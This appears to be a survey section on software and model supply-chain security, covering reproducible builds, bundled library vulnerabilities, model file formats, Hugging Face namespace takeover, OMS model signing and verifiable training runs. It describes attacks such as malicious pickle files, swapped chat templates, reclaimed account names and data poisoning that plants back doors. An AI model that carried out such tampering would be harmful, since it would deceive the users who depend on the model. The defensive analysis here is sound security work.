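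Among libraries with at least one published vulnerability, this method identified 94.9% of the copies. Accounting for the distributions' repairs made the largest difference for PCRE2, a text-matching library. Going by the original project's version number, 61 of the 70 packages that bundle it were vulnerable, but only two were vulnerable after accounting for the repairs.

The method also did far better than four existing tools. At most a third of the vulnerabilities each of those tools reported were real. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because its own hash matching supplied the correct answers for 188 of the 217 test files. But a manual check of 97 other files against the projects' build scripts found no errors.

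For ten chosen vulnerabilities, one study found 39 packages whose latest release bundled a vulnerable library and could reach the flawed function from Python. Another 312 packages required an old, vulnerable version of a package and could reach the flaw through it. Attackers may not be able to exploit every flaw that a package can reach, because an exploit may need input that the program never receives.

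Pinning partly causes the outdated libraries. A project that pins its build container also pins the libraries inside it, and auditwheel copies them into every new wheel. One widely used container image is based on CentOS 7, which stopped receiving security updates in June 2024. Updating the system packages before each build solves the problem, but then the same commit can produce a different wheel later. A project can get both security updates and repeatable builds by pinning the image by digest and updating the pin regularly, as with a lock file.

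### Inventories inside wheels

Scanners often miss bundled libraries. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) reports that two common scanners, Syft and Grype, detected none of the 16 libraries bundled in the wheel for Pillow, an image-processing package. One of these libraries, libwebp, had a flaw in 2023 that attackers were exploiting and could reach through Pillow. A user who scanned for libwebp would not have learned that Pillow needed an update.

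Under PEP 770, a wheel can hold several bills of materials in any format, so each build tool can add its own without altering the others. Maturin, which builds Python packages from Rust code, can include one for the Rust dependencies, one that auditwheel writes and any that the developer supplies. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects on PyPI were including bills of materials later in 2025.

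The automatic inventories are incomplete. Auditwheel lists only the libraries it copies from Linux packages, so it omits those the maintainer compiled from source, which made up about 40% of the copies in the vulnerability study. It also cannot list a library such as MKL that is compiled into PyTorch's own files. Only 881 of the 1,878 packages use auditwheel. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn that users may mistake a partial list for a complete one.

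### An attempt to rebuild PyTorch

Compiling PyTorch from source takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to its instructions. The instructions allow any version of the GCC compiler from 11.3 on, so two people who follow them may use different versions and get different files. Anyone trying to match the official wheel has to find out what PyTorch's own pipeline used.

Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes such an attempt. The company sells packages that it builds from source, and it wanted its PyTorch wheels to behave exactly like the official ones. It started with a PyTorch command that prints how the installed copy was built:

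```
GCC 13.3
Intel oneAPI Math Kernel Library 2024.2
Intel MKL-DNN v3.7.1
CUDA_VERSION=12.8
```

The dependency list was incomplete, and Chainguard's engineers had to find others by reading the code and running tests. Their first wheels crashed before any test could run. PyTorch's build scripts had included a copy of OpenBLAS that was on the build machine, although no one had requested it, and it conflicted with the copy in NumPy. A standard GitHub provenance record would not have listed the extra library.

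Testing PyTorch was also expensive. A full run of its tests on one GPU took over 30 hours. Chainguard wanted to test both its own wheels and the official ones for four Python versions and three CUDA versions, a total of 24 runs and 720 hours. On machines with eight GPUs, that would have cost about $22,500 per PyTorch release. The engineers moved most tests to older GPUs and tested each Python and CUDA version at least once instead of testing every combination. The tests still exposed at least three differences between Chainguard's wheels and the official ones.

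Chainguard reports that its PyTorch wheels pass the full test suite and have SLSA Level 2 provenance. It does not report a bit-for-bit comparison with the official wheels, which would almost certainly have failed because Chainguard used its own compiler setup. Customers can therefore choose Chainguard's build over PyTorch's. However, the rebuild is not evidence that the official wheel matches its source, because a back door that no test triggers would have gone unnoticed.

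NumPy's build is closer to one that outsiders can repeat. Its release instructions describe fully reproducible wheels as a long-term goal. The project requires its release pipeline to pin all dependencies and actions, but GitHub may still change the machines and containers it provides.

### Four ways to fix a whole environment

A researcher who wants the same setup next year has to fix the compilers, system libraries and CUDA version as well as the Python packages. Four approaches are common:

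| Approach | What it pins | What it rebuilds | Whom the user trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| conda with a lock file | Every package file, by digest | Nothing | Whoever built the packages |
| Spack with a signed build cache | Version, compiler, options and processor type of each package | Whatever the cache lacks | The holder of the cache's signing key |
| Nix or Guix | Source code and build recipe of each package, down to the C library | Whatever the cache lacks, or everything if the user wants | The holder of the cache's signing key, for anything the user does not rebuild |
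| Container image named by digest | Every file in the image | Nothing | Whoever built the image |

Conda is a package manager that installs Python packages as well as compilers, CUDA libraries and other software not written in Python. An ordinary conda environment file lists package names and sometimes versions. A tool such as conda-lock turns it into a list of exact files with digests. Installing these prebuilt files is quick and needs no compiler, but the user gets whatever the builders uploaded.

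Spack is used mainly on supercomputers, where users want code compiled for a particular processor. It builds from source by default, but it can also download prebuilt packages from a cache and check their signatures. Administrators often configure Spack to use the CUDA or communication libraries already on the machine, and its lock file does not pin the contents of those libraries.

Nix and Guix treat a build as a function of its inputs. Each package has a recipe that gives the digest of the source code and names every dependency. The build runs in isolation, so it cannot pick up a stray copy of OpenBLAS as Chainguard's build did. The package manager names the output folder after a hash of all the inputs. If any input changes, even the compiler, the package gets a new folder and the old one stays usable. Guix does the most to guard against Thompson's malicious compiler. Since 2023 its developers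 have been able to build their compilers from source, starting from a 357-byte program that a person can read.

A container pinned by digest is usually enough to run an old program again, but the digest does not show how the image was built. Building from the same Dockerfile a year later will normally produce a different image.

All four use the host machine's Linux kernel and GPU driver, and NVIDIA's container software inserts the host's driver libraries into the running container. They can pin closed CUDA libraries but cannot rebuild them from source. Guix's main collection excludes these libraries because it accepts only free software.

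### Reproducibility in the Nix collection

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested how well this model works on nixpkgs, the Nix package collection. They took 17 snapshots of the collection, about four months apart, from July 2017 to April 2023, and rebuilt the packages in each between June and October 2024. The 709,816 builds took 14,296 hours. For each build, they fetched the original source, tools and dependencies from the official Nix cache, ran the recipe on their own machines and compared the result bit for bit with the original output.

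| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Builds that completed | 99.68% to 99.95%, depending on the snapshot |
| Identical output, all packages | 69% to 91%, except in June 2020 |
| Identical output, Python packages | 27.6% in December 2017, 98.3% in April 2023 |
| Identical output, Perl packages | Over 98% throughout |
| Identical output, Haskell packages | About 60% |

In June 2020 the share of reproducible Python packages fell to 6% because a new version of pip had changed how it compiled Python files. Thousands of packages stayed unreproducible until the problem was fixed.

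The 98.3% for Python packages in Nix is far above the 15% to 19% of rebuilt wheels that matched in Dietrich and White's study. Nix compares its rebuild with its own earlier output, made from the same recipe with the same tools, whereas rebuilding a PyPI wheel requires guessing the build setup. Malka and colleagues did not compare Nix's packages with the wheels on PyPI, so their result does not show that the two match.

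Their design also made success more likely. They took source code from the cache, so sources that had since vanished from their original sites did not cause Nix builds to fail. They skipped packages missing from the cache. By default, these include packages with closed licences, such as the CUDA libraries, so the results do not cover GPU builds of PyTorch.

Many of the improvements were accidental. In a random sample of 100 changes that made a package reproducible, 93 did not mention reproducibility and 76 were routine updates. Eight of the 15 changes that fixed the most packages did mention it, so deliberate work mattered more there. The small set of core packages that the Nix community monitors has stayed above 95% reproducible since May 2019.

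### When the source code disappears

Research papers often link to a repository on a hosting site, and the link breaks if the owner deletes or renames the repository or the site closes. In 2020 Bitbucket removed every repository that used Mercurial, an alternative to Git. A commit hash in the paper identifies the code, but readers can retrieve that code only if someone kept a copy.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria started in 2016, collects and preserves public source code. It gives every file, directory, commit and release an identifier computed from its content. The identifier for a Git commit contains Git's own commit hash, so the one for Transformers 5.8.0 begins `swh:1:rev:049d2bf1`. The format became an international standard in 2025.

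Papers cite software more often by DOI, the identifier journals use for articles, than by Software Heritage identifier. A DOI is a registered name that points to a web page, so users rely on the page's operator to keep serving the same files. A Software Heritage identifier contains a hash of the code, which users can recompute to check a copy, whoever supplied it. Guix can also fetch source code from the Software Heritage archive if the original site no longer has it.

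The archive holds only what it has found or what somebody has asked it to save, so authors should check that their commit is there before they publish. It does not normally keep datasets or trained models, so a program that needs them may still be impossible to run.

### How often published code still runs

Three large studies have tried to run research code automatically. Two of them used Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, text and saved results.

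- Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run the 863,878 that had a clear Python version and order of execution.
- Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 scripts in R, a language for statistics, that researchers had deposited in the Harvard Dataverse archive.
- Samuel and Mietchen (2024) collected notebooks linked to biomedical papers. Of 22,578 in Python, 15,817 came with a standard file listing their dependencies, and those dependencies could still be installed for 10,388.

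| Study | Code that the researchers ran | Finished without an error | Gave the saved results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 notebooks | 24% | 4% |
| Trisovic and colleagues | Over 9,000 R scripts | 26%, or 44% after automatic repairs | Not measured |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 notebooks | 11.6% | 8.5% |

The rates are not directly comparable because each study chose its code differently. Only 3.9% of all the Python notebooks that Samuel and Mietchen found reproduced their saved results. A person who knew the field could probably get more of the code to run than an automatic test can.

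Missing modules were the most common error in both notebook studies, and a complete lock file would prevent many of those failures. The other frequent problem was missing data files, which package managers cannot supply.

### The same program and the same result

A bit-for-bit rebuild shows that two people have the same program, but the program can still give them different numbers. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of a sum can change the result:

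$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001 \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$

OpenBLAS chooses its routines to suit the processor when the program starts, and different routines may add numbers in different orders. The same NumPy wheel can therefore give slightly different answers on two computers. Training on GPUs adds variation, even between runs on one machine.

Different binaries often give the same or nearly the same results. Two wheels that differ only in their timestamps produce identical output, and two versions of a maths library usually agree to many decimal places. A scientist repeating an analysis would normally accept either difference, but a rebuilder looking for tampering has to explain every difference, because malicious code need not change the numbers.

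Scientists therefore need to decide in advance how large a difference they will tolerate. In Samuel and Mietchen's study, 324 notebooks ran without errors but gave results that differed from the saved ones. Some such differences come from random numbers or the date of the run, and others come from a changed library that alters the paper's conclusion. An automatic comparison can separate them only if its tolerance fits the analysis.

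## Pinning, hashing and signing model files

A lock file can pin every package in a program and still leave out the model, which the program usually downloads from a hub after it starts. Users can rarely verify a model by rebuilding it, because training a large model again costs far more than compiling a package, and a second run would normally produce different weights. They have to rely on commit hashes, file digests and signatures instead.

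### What a model download contains

On Hugging Face, a model is a Git repository with several kinds of file:

| File | What it holds | Can it run code when a program loads it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors format | The learned numbers | No |
| Weights in pickle format (often `.bin` or `.pt`) | The learned numbers, with instructions for loading them | Yes, unless the loader restricts it |
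| Configuration | The model's architecture and settings | Not itself, but it can point to Python code |
| Tokenizer | Rules for splitting text into the units the model reads | Normally not |
| Chat template | The layout that turns a conversation into one input text | Only limited template commands |
| Python files | Program code for an unusual architecture | Yes, if the user allows it |

Older PyTorch models store their weights with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that the loader follows to rebuild the objects, and an instruction can call almost any Python function. Whoever writes the file can therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loads it.

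Hugging Face's safetensors format has no place for executable instructions. A header gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loader only copies them into memory. An attacker can still change the numbers, so a safetensors file needs a digest or signature as much as a pickle file does.

PyTorch also has a restricted loader for pickle files, which accepts only a short list of operations. It became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Three months later, PyTorch disclosed that an attacker could bypass the restricted loader in versions up to 2.5.1.

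*PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, and restricted loaders could not open 15% of those models. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and flagged 51,700 models, or about 3.7%. The flags include files that only looked suspicious, so the flagged models may not all be malicious.

Storing weights as safetensors does not protect users from code in the model's repository. Transformers runs such code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which some models require. The configuration can also refer to code in a different repository. Pinning the model then fixes the reference but not the code, which the user has to pin separately with `code_revision`. A pinned GitHub action that calls an unpinned one has the same weakness.

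### What each kind of request fetches

Suppose the invented account example-lab publishes a model called tinytalk. A program can request it in four ways:

```
from_pretrained("example-lab/tinytalk")
from_pretrained("example-lab/tinytalk", revision="main")
from_pretrained("example-lab/tinytalk", revision="v1.0")
from_pretrained("example-lab/tinytalk", revision="5d20c9e1…")
```

The last line uses a full commit hash, shortened here. The owner uploads new weights as commit a81f, then moves the tag v1.0 to that commit, and later deletes the account. A stranger then registers the account name and uploads a different model.

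| Request | At first | After the new upload | After the tag moves | After the stranger's upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 5d20 | a81f | a81f | The stranger's model |
| Branch `main` | 5d20 | a81f | a81f | The stranger's model |
| Tag `v1.0` | 5d20 | 5d20 | a81f | The stranger's model, if it has that tag |
| Full commit hash | 5d20 | 5d20 | 5d20 | An error |

Hugging Face's documentation, *Downloading files*, makes the revision optional in its download functions, and a request that gives only the name fetches the newest commit on the main branch. A server that restarts can therefore load a different model from the one it ran the day before. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, flags the first three requests as unsafe under its rule *B615*.

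A request for `main` can even mix files from two versions. According to the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a full-repository download looks up the commit once and takes every file from it, but some single-file downloads do not. If the owner uploads a change between two such downloads, a program could combine old weights with a new configuration.

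The commit hash covers the weights even though they are too large for ordinary Git storage. For each large file, Git stores a small pointer file that contains the large file's SHA-256 digest, and the commit hash covers the pointer. Unless the user's software recomputes that digest, the user still depends on the hub to send the right file. The user should also check that the commit is on the main branch, because Hugging Face stores changes proposed by outsiders in the same repository.

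### Abandoned account names

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group demonstrated the weakness described in the last column of the table on two cloud platforms. They found that when an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name and publish models at the old addresses.

If the owner only deletes the account, programs that use its models fail, and their developers have a reason to investigate. The danger is greater if the owner first transfers the models to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working and their developers notice nothing. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the programs receive the stranger's files.

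Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, and both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Saraf and Balassiano registered one deleted account name for each platform and uploaded a harmless demonstration of the attack. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines that ran them. They had limited permissions inside a container on Vertex AI, and the permissions of the model's endpoint on Azure.

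They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names strangers could claim, sometimes in default settings and example notebooks. When they published their findings in September 2025, Hugging Face had not solved the underlying problem.

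Pinning a commit hash would have made downloads fail after each takeover, since the stranger's repository would not have contained the pinned commit. If the stranger had copied the original history, users would have received the original files. Pinning does not keep a service running after its model disappears, so Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a scanned copy in storage that the user controls.

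### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A commit hash identifies a version but gives no evidence of who published it, and it is of little use once somebody copies the files out of the repository. A signature can be distributed with the files. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format came out of work by Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes how it works, as does *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), later guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

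1. The signing program computes a digest for each file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest and puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same text.
3. It wraps the manifest in an in-toto statement, the format that package provenance also uses.
4. It signs the statement once, with a stored key or through Sigstore.
5. It saves the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them in one separate file. The model's own files do not change.

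The user's program checks the signer's identity and the signature, recomputes the files' digests and compares them with the manifest. A single signature for the whole folder also lets the program detect files mixed from different releases. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid.

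Suppose example-lab signs tinytalk, and somebody who controls a download server replaces the chat template.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 7ab3… | 7ab3… |
| `tokenizer.json` | e01d… | e01d… |
| `chat_template.jinja` | c95e… | 04d1… |
| `model-00001.safetensors` | 38f6… | 38f6… |
| `model-00002.safetensors` | b274… | b274… |

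The signature is still valid because the manifest has not changed, but the third digest does not match, so the program rejects the model. The attacker has three ways to respond:

- If the attacker edits the manifest to match the new template, the signature no longer fits the manifest.
- If the attacker signs a new manifest, the signature is valid but names the wrong signer, as with the copied fastkernels repository.
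- If the attacker deletes the signature, the outcome depends on whether the user's program refuses unsigned models.

The check catches the swap only because example-lab signed every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign only the weights and treat templates and configuration as editable. An attacker who changes those files can alter the model's behavior without invalidating the signature. Users should also reject files that are missing from the manifest, since an added Python file would not change any listed digest.

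A model with a valid signature can also be the wrong release. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older model signed by the same party, perhaps one with a known flaw. The user can prevent this by checking the model's name and version as well as the signature, or by pinning the digest of the manifest.

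The format accepts bare keys, self-signed certificates, certificates from a company's own authority, and Sigstore's short-lived keys. A user checks a Sigstore signature with one command, and has to supply the expected identity:

```
model_signing verify tinytalk --signature model.sig \
    --identity "<signer>" --identity_provider "<provider>"
```

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists protection against data poisoning as a benefit of model signing, but signing protects only against changes made afterwards. If somebody poisons the data before training, the publisher will unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

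### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to do this at scale. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models, signed each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, checked the signature and displayed the result.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, a program for PGP signatures, and marks those commits as verified. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models used GPG signing. Publishers have to manage their own keys, which also caused trouble for PGP on PyPI.

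Checking model signatures is less advanced than creating them. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that users who deploy a model from ordinary storage or a hub still had to set up the signature check themselves. Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures before a model server starts, but an administrator has to select which servers it covers. Many users also run a compressed copy of the model, and Liu and Tsai stress that the original signature does not cover it.

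### The time it takes to hash a large model

A package takes a fraction of a second to hash, but a large model can take half an hour. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured their signing program on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.1 seconds |
| Gemma 7B | 48 GB | 1.7 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
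| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

Hashing speed dropped from about 28 GB to about 1.2 GB a second for the larger models because the machine had to read them from disk, while the operating system had kept a copy of the smaller ones in memory. Signing added about half a second at any size, and checking the signature took 6 milliseconds, so hashing accounts for nearly all of the time.

To use many processors at once, the program splits large files into pieces $C_1, \dots, C_n$ of 1 GB and hashes the list of their digests:

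$d = H(H(C_1)\,\|\,H(C_2)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,H(C_n))$

Here $\|$ denotes concatenation of digests. The result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest and depends on the piece size, so the signer and the user have to split the file in the same way.

A program can avoid most of the delay by hashing the data as it arrives. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 GB of files on a cloud server with 32 GB of memory. The plain download took 37 minutes, and hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read everything from disk again. He has proposed that KServe, a widely used program for running models on servers, hash files as they download, but its developers had not yet accepted the proposal when he published.

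A check at download time misses changes made later on the user's disk. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check to the GPU, where it covers the copy of the weights that the model will use. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once, and combines the digests in a hash tree like Rekor's. Checking there also suits systems that load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, without a program on the main processor handling them.

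The largest model in Sentry's tests, GPT-2 XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 GB. With SHA-3, Sentry hashed it on a GPU up to 269 times as fast as the CPU did. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to compute, the speedup was at most 30-fold on the same GPU and 52-fold on a data-centre GPU. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory.

The comparison overstates Sentry's speed advantage, because the main processor hashed the model as one long stream, which took up to 26 seconds. Hashing 8.6 GB would take well under a second at the speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues reached for models already in memory. The stronger argument for Sentry is that it checks the weights immediately before use. However, it runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and its model digest covers the weights but not the configuration or tokenizer.

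Sentry can also check training data, which a training program normally shuffles. It converts each example $x_i$ into a digest and adds the digests,

$D = \sum_i h(x_i) \bmod q$

so the total is the same in any order. With small batches, this took 13% of the data-loading time for a set of images and 5% for a set of texts, compared with 41% and 76% on the main processor. But the total is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset once, so a model may already have trained on altered data when the check fails.

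### The case for carrying package signing over to models

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that models have a supply chain much like that of packages. Training data corresponds to dependencies, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the artifact. They point to attacks at several of these stages. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run, and in 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which would have let an attacker replace models in other people's accounts.

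They do not expect technical measures to prevent such attacks, since nobody has managed to stop malware or password theft elsewhere. They aim to detect attacks instead, using an approach modeled on Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates created after attackers broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. Sigstore's log already helps detect attacks on packages and could do the same for models.

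The paper considers the objections that machine-learning tools change too quickly for a standard and that signing takes too long. It answers the first by giving the job to model hubs, so that the many frameworks need not change, and the second with the timings above. The timings are convincing for publishers, who sign once, but less so for a service that starts hundreds of copies of a model a day, unless it hashes during the download.

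Leaving the work to hubs also creates risks. A hub that signs every upload will also sign uploads from a thief with a stolen password or token, and a hub that confirms its users' identities becomes another identity provider that an attacker could take over. Signing eliminates the risk of a dishonest distributor only if the publisher signs with an identity the distributor does not control, although CoSAI writes that signing means this risk is "completely eliminated". Otherwise, the distributor could sign as the publisher, who would have to notice the false entry in the log.

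### Proofs about training data

A signature doesn't show what went into a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for a developer to prove whether a particular text or image was in the training data without revealing the rest.

1. For each item $D$, the developer uses a secret key $k$ to compute a position, $j = H(F_k(D))$. The function $F$ gives results that nobody else can predict but that anyone can check with the public key.
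2. At that position the developer stores $H(D, r)$, where $r$ is a random number that keeps others from testing guesses.
3. The developer combines all entries in a hash tree and publishes its root with the model.
4. When someone asks about an item, the developer proves which position it would have, and then proves that the position holds the item or is empty.

Building the tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. The method is fast enough to use, and someone who adapts an existing model with a few hundred images could use it to show that none of them came from a particular artist.

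Nothing ties the list to the data that the developer used. A developer who trained on a pirated book could leave it off the list and then correctly prove that the list does not contain it. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator or secure hardware could confirm the list. The proof also covers only exact copies, so the same book with one altered character counts as a different item.

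### CoSAI's three stages

CoSAI recommends that organisations start with simple signatures and add to them:

| Level | What the organisation signs | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's files | Who published them, and that nobody has changed them |
| 2 | Also links to the signed models and data it built on | Where the model came from, step by step |
| 3 | Also structured claims about the training process, test results and legal compliance | Whether the model meets the user's own rules, automatically |

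CoSAI's levels measure how much an organisation signs, whereas SLSA's measure how hard a record is to forge. A company at CoSAI's third level could use a key kept on an employee's laptop to sign detailed claims about its training. CoSAI relies on users to decide which signers to trust, and to stop trusting any found to have signed something false. This works for well-known companies, but not for a new account with no reputation to lose.

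CoSAI also advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. It advises users to check the signature after downloading the model and, if possible, again just before loading it into memory. The OMS tools of 2025 supported only the first level, and their developers planned to add signed records of how a model was made.

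## Tying a model to its training run and its later conversions

If example-lab signs tinytalk, the invented model from the signing example, a user can check that the weights are the ones example-lab released. The signature is not evidence that example-lab trained them with the data and code it describes. An outsider could check that a package was built from its stated source by rebuilding it and comparing digests, but retraining a model normally gives different weights even without tampering.

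Many users run a smaller copy of a model, which somebody other than the developer made by rounding the weights to about 4 bits each. The developer's signature on the original weights does not cover that copy.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly. Each gradient is a sum of many small contributions, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, as with the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 earlier.

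A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a family of language models, attributes most of the variation between runs to the order in which these threads add their results to a shared total. In *DASH* (2026), identical gradient computations gave results that differed by around 0.0001. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the last one, so the differences build up. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such effects produce meaningfully different models.

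Most machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. That does not help an auditor with other hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several more causes of differences:

- Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ as one "fused" instruction that rounds once. Others multiply and then add, which rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.
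- Each type of chip has its own random number generator, so the same seed gives different numbers.
- Changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order in which the model sees its training data.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

DeepSeek built deterministic routines for training and running its models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its engineers gave each group of threads its own running total, then added the totals in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek uses the routines to find faults and to keep its training and serving programs consistent. Outsiders cannot use them to audit the training run, because DeepSeek releases the weights but not the training data.

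Fixing the order of additions can slow a model more when it is serving users, because a server handles several requests at once and their number affects that order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that rewritten GPU routines gave identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, at first with a slowdown of about 61.5%. A later version, built into the serving program SGLang, reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that the number of GPUs sharing a model also changes its output, and it too fixes the order of addition to prevent this.

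OPEN-1B is the most complete attempt at training that outsiders can check. The company Gensyn trained this language model of 1.6 billion parameters and released the pretraining data, the code, the weights from every hundredth step and a hash for each step. Its arithmetic library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip, never uses the fused multiply-add instruction and treats extremely small numbers as zero. It computes each random number from the seed and a position, and the data come in the same order however many GPUs are used. An NVIDIA GPU, an Apple laptop and a CPU should therefore all produce the same bits.

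Donaghy and colleagues measured the slowdown on 48 GPUs. The last column is calculated from their measured speeds for the training run's 400 billion tokens (word fragments).

| Training setup | Tokens per second | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 1,136,000 | 4 days |
| Reproducible, without hashing | 217,500 | 21 days |
| Reproducible, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 27 days |

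Donaghy and colleagues put the overhead at about five times, excluding hashing, which takes about six seconds a step and raises the factor to 6.7. OPEN-1B used 8-bit numbers in much of its arithmetic, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, reproducible arithmetic was 8.8 times as slow as PyTorch. The gap was wider on a single machine with eight GPUs, where a slow network could not limit PyTorch's speed.

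Because of the cost, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it does worse on benchmarks. A company training a leading model would be unlikely to accept a sixfold slowdown to help auditors. DeepSeek's experience suggests that making training repeatable on one company's own hardware adds much less overhead than making it repeatable on everyone's.

### Replaying part of a run

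An auditor can check a single step of OPEN-1B's training by replaying on one device the work that the 48 GPUs shared and comparing the hash of the result with the published one. A single GPU of the kind used for the training would need about 15 minutes per step, judging by the speed of the eight-GPU machine. The run had about 85,000 steps, so checking them all would take that GPU more than two years. Gensyn hopes many volunteers will share the checking.

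Until they have covered every step, the chance of catching a cheat depends on how many steps the cheat affected. If a developer slipped undisclosed data into $m$ steps and auditors replayed a random share $p$ of all steps, they would notice with probability

$P = 1 - (1 - p)^m$

Replaying a quarter of the training steps would catch a change to ten steps 94% of the time, but a change to one step only 25% of the time. Small changes matter because, according to Donaghy and colleagues, a few data points can be enough to plant a back door. The auditors also run Gensyn's proprietary RepOps library, so they still depend on the company for the arithmetic.

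Other methods accept approximate repetition. In a proof of training data, the developer hands over a record of the run, and a verifier checks whether it fits the stated data and procedure. Donaghy and colleagues object that such checks are only probabilistic and can miss a back door. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that the verifier needs the whole training set, which developers usually keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, would avoid this problem, but no such system has yet scaled to large models with proofs of reasonable size and running time.

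### Signed records and attested hardware

A developer who cannot make training repeatable can at least sign a description of it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers record the following for each run and sign it through Sigstore as an in-toto statement tied to the model's digest:

- the datasets, with versions or digests, and how the run sampled them
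- the commits of the training code and its configuration
- lock files and the digest of the container image
- hashes of the training settings, the type of GPU and the driver versions
- the start and end times and a checksum of the logs

A second set of claims describes the release: its file format, any code it contains, the results of security scans and the permissions the model needs. Before an organisation uses a model, a program called a promotion gate checks both sets and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded, and the gate quarantines it with a note on what is missing.

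Tan and colleagues report no measurements for the proposal, but they plan to test how many attack steps the gate detects, how much time it adds and how many false alarms it raises. They acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect a back door in the weights. Some of the entries are hashes, which keep the training settings private, so outsiders can check those settings only if the developer later discloses them.

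*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) builds and times a similar gate, which checks signed test results before a release. On a laptop, the gate took 0.4 milliseconds to check nine records and 45 milliseconds to check a thousand. It was tested on nine kinds of fault or manipulation. A version that checked little more than whether the signatures were valid stopped three of them. It missed, for instance, a robustness test signed by the model's own team. The full gate, which also checked who had signed, for which version and for which use, stopped eight. Checking signed records therefore takes almost no time compared with OPEN-1B's reproducible arithmetic, but the verifier has to trust whoever signed them.

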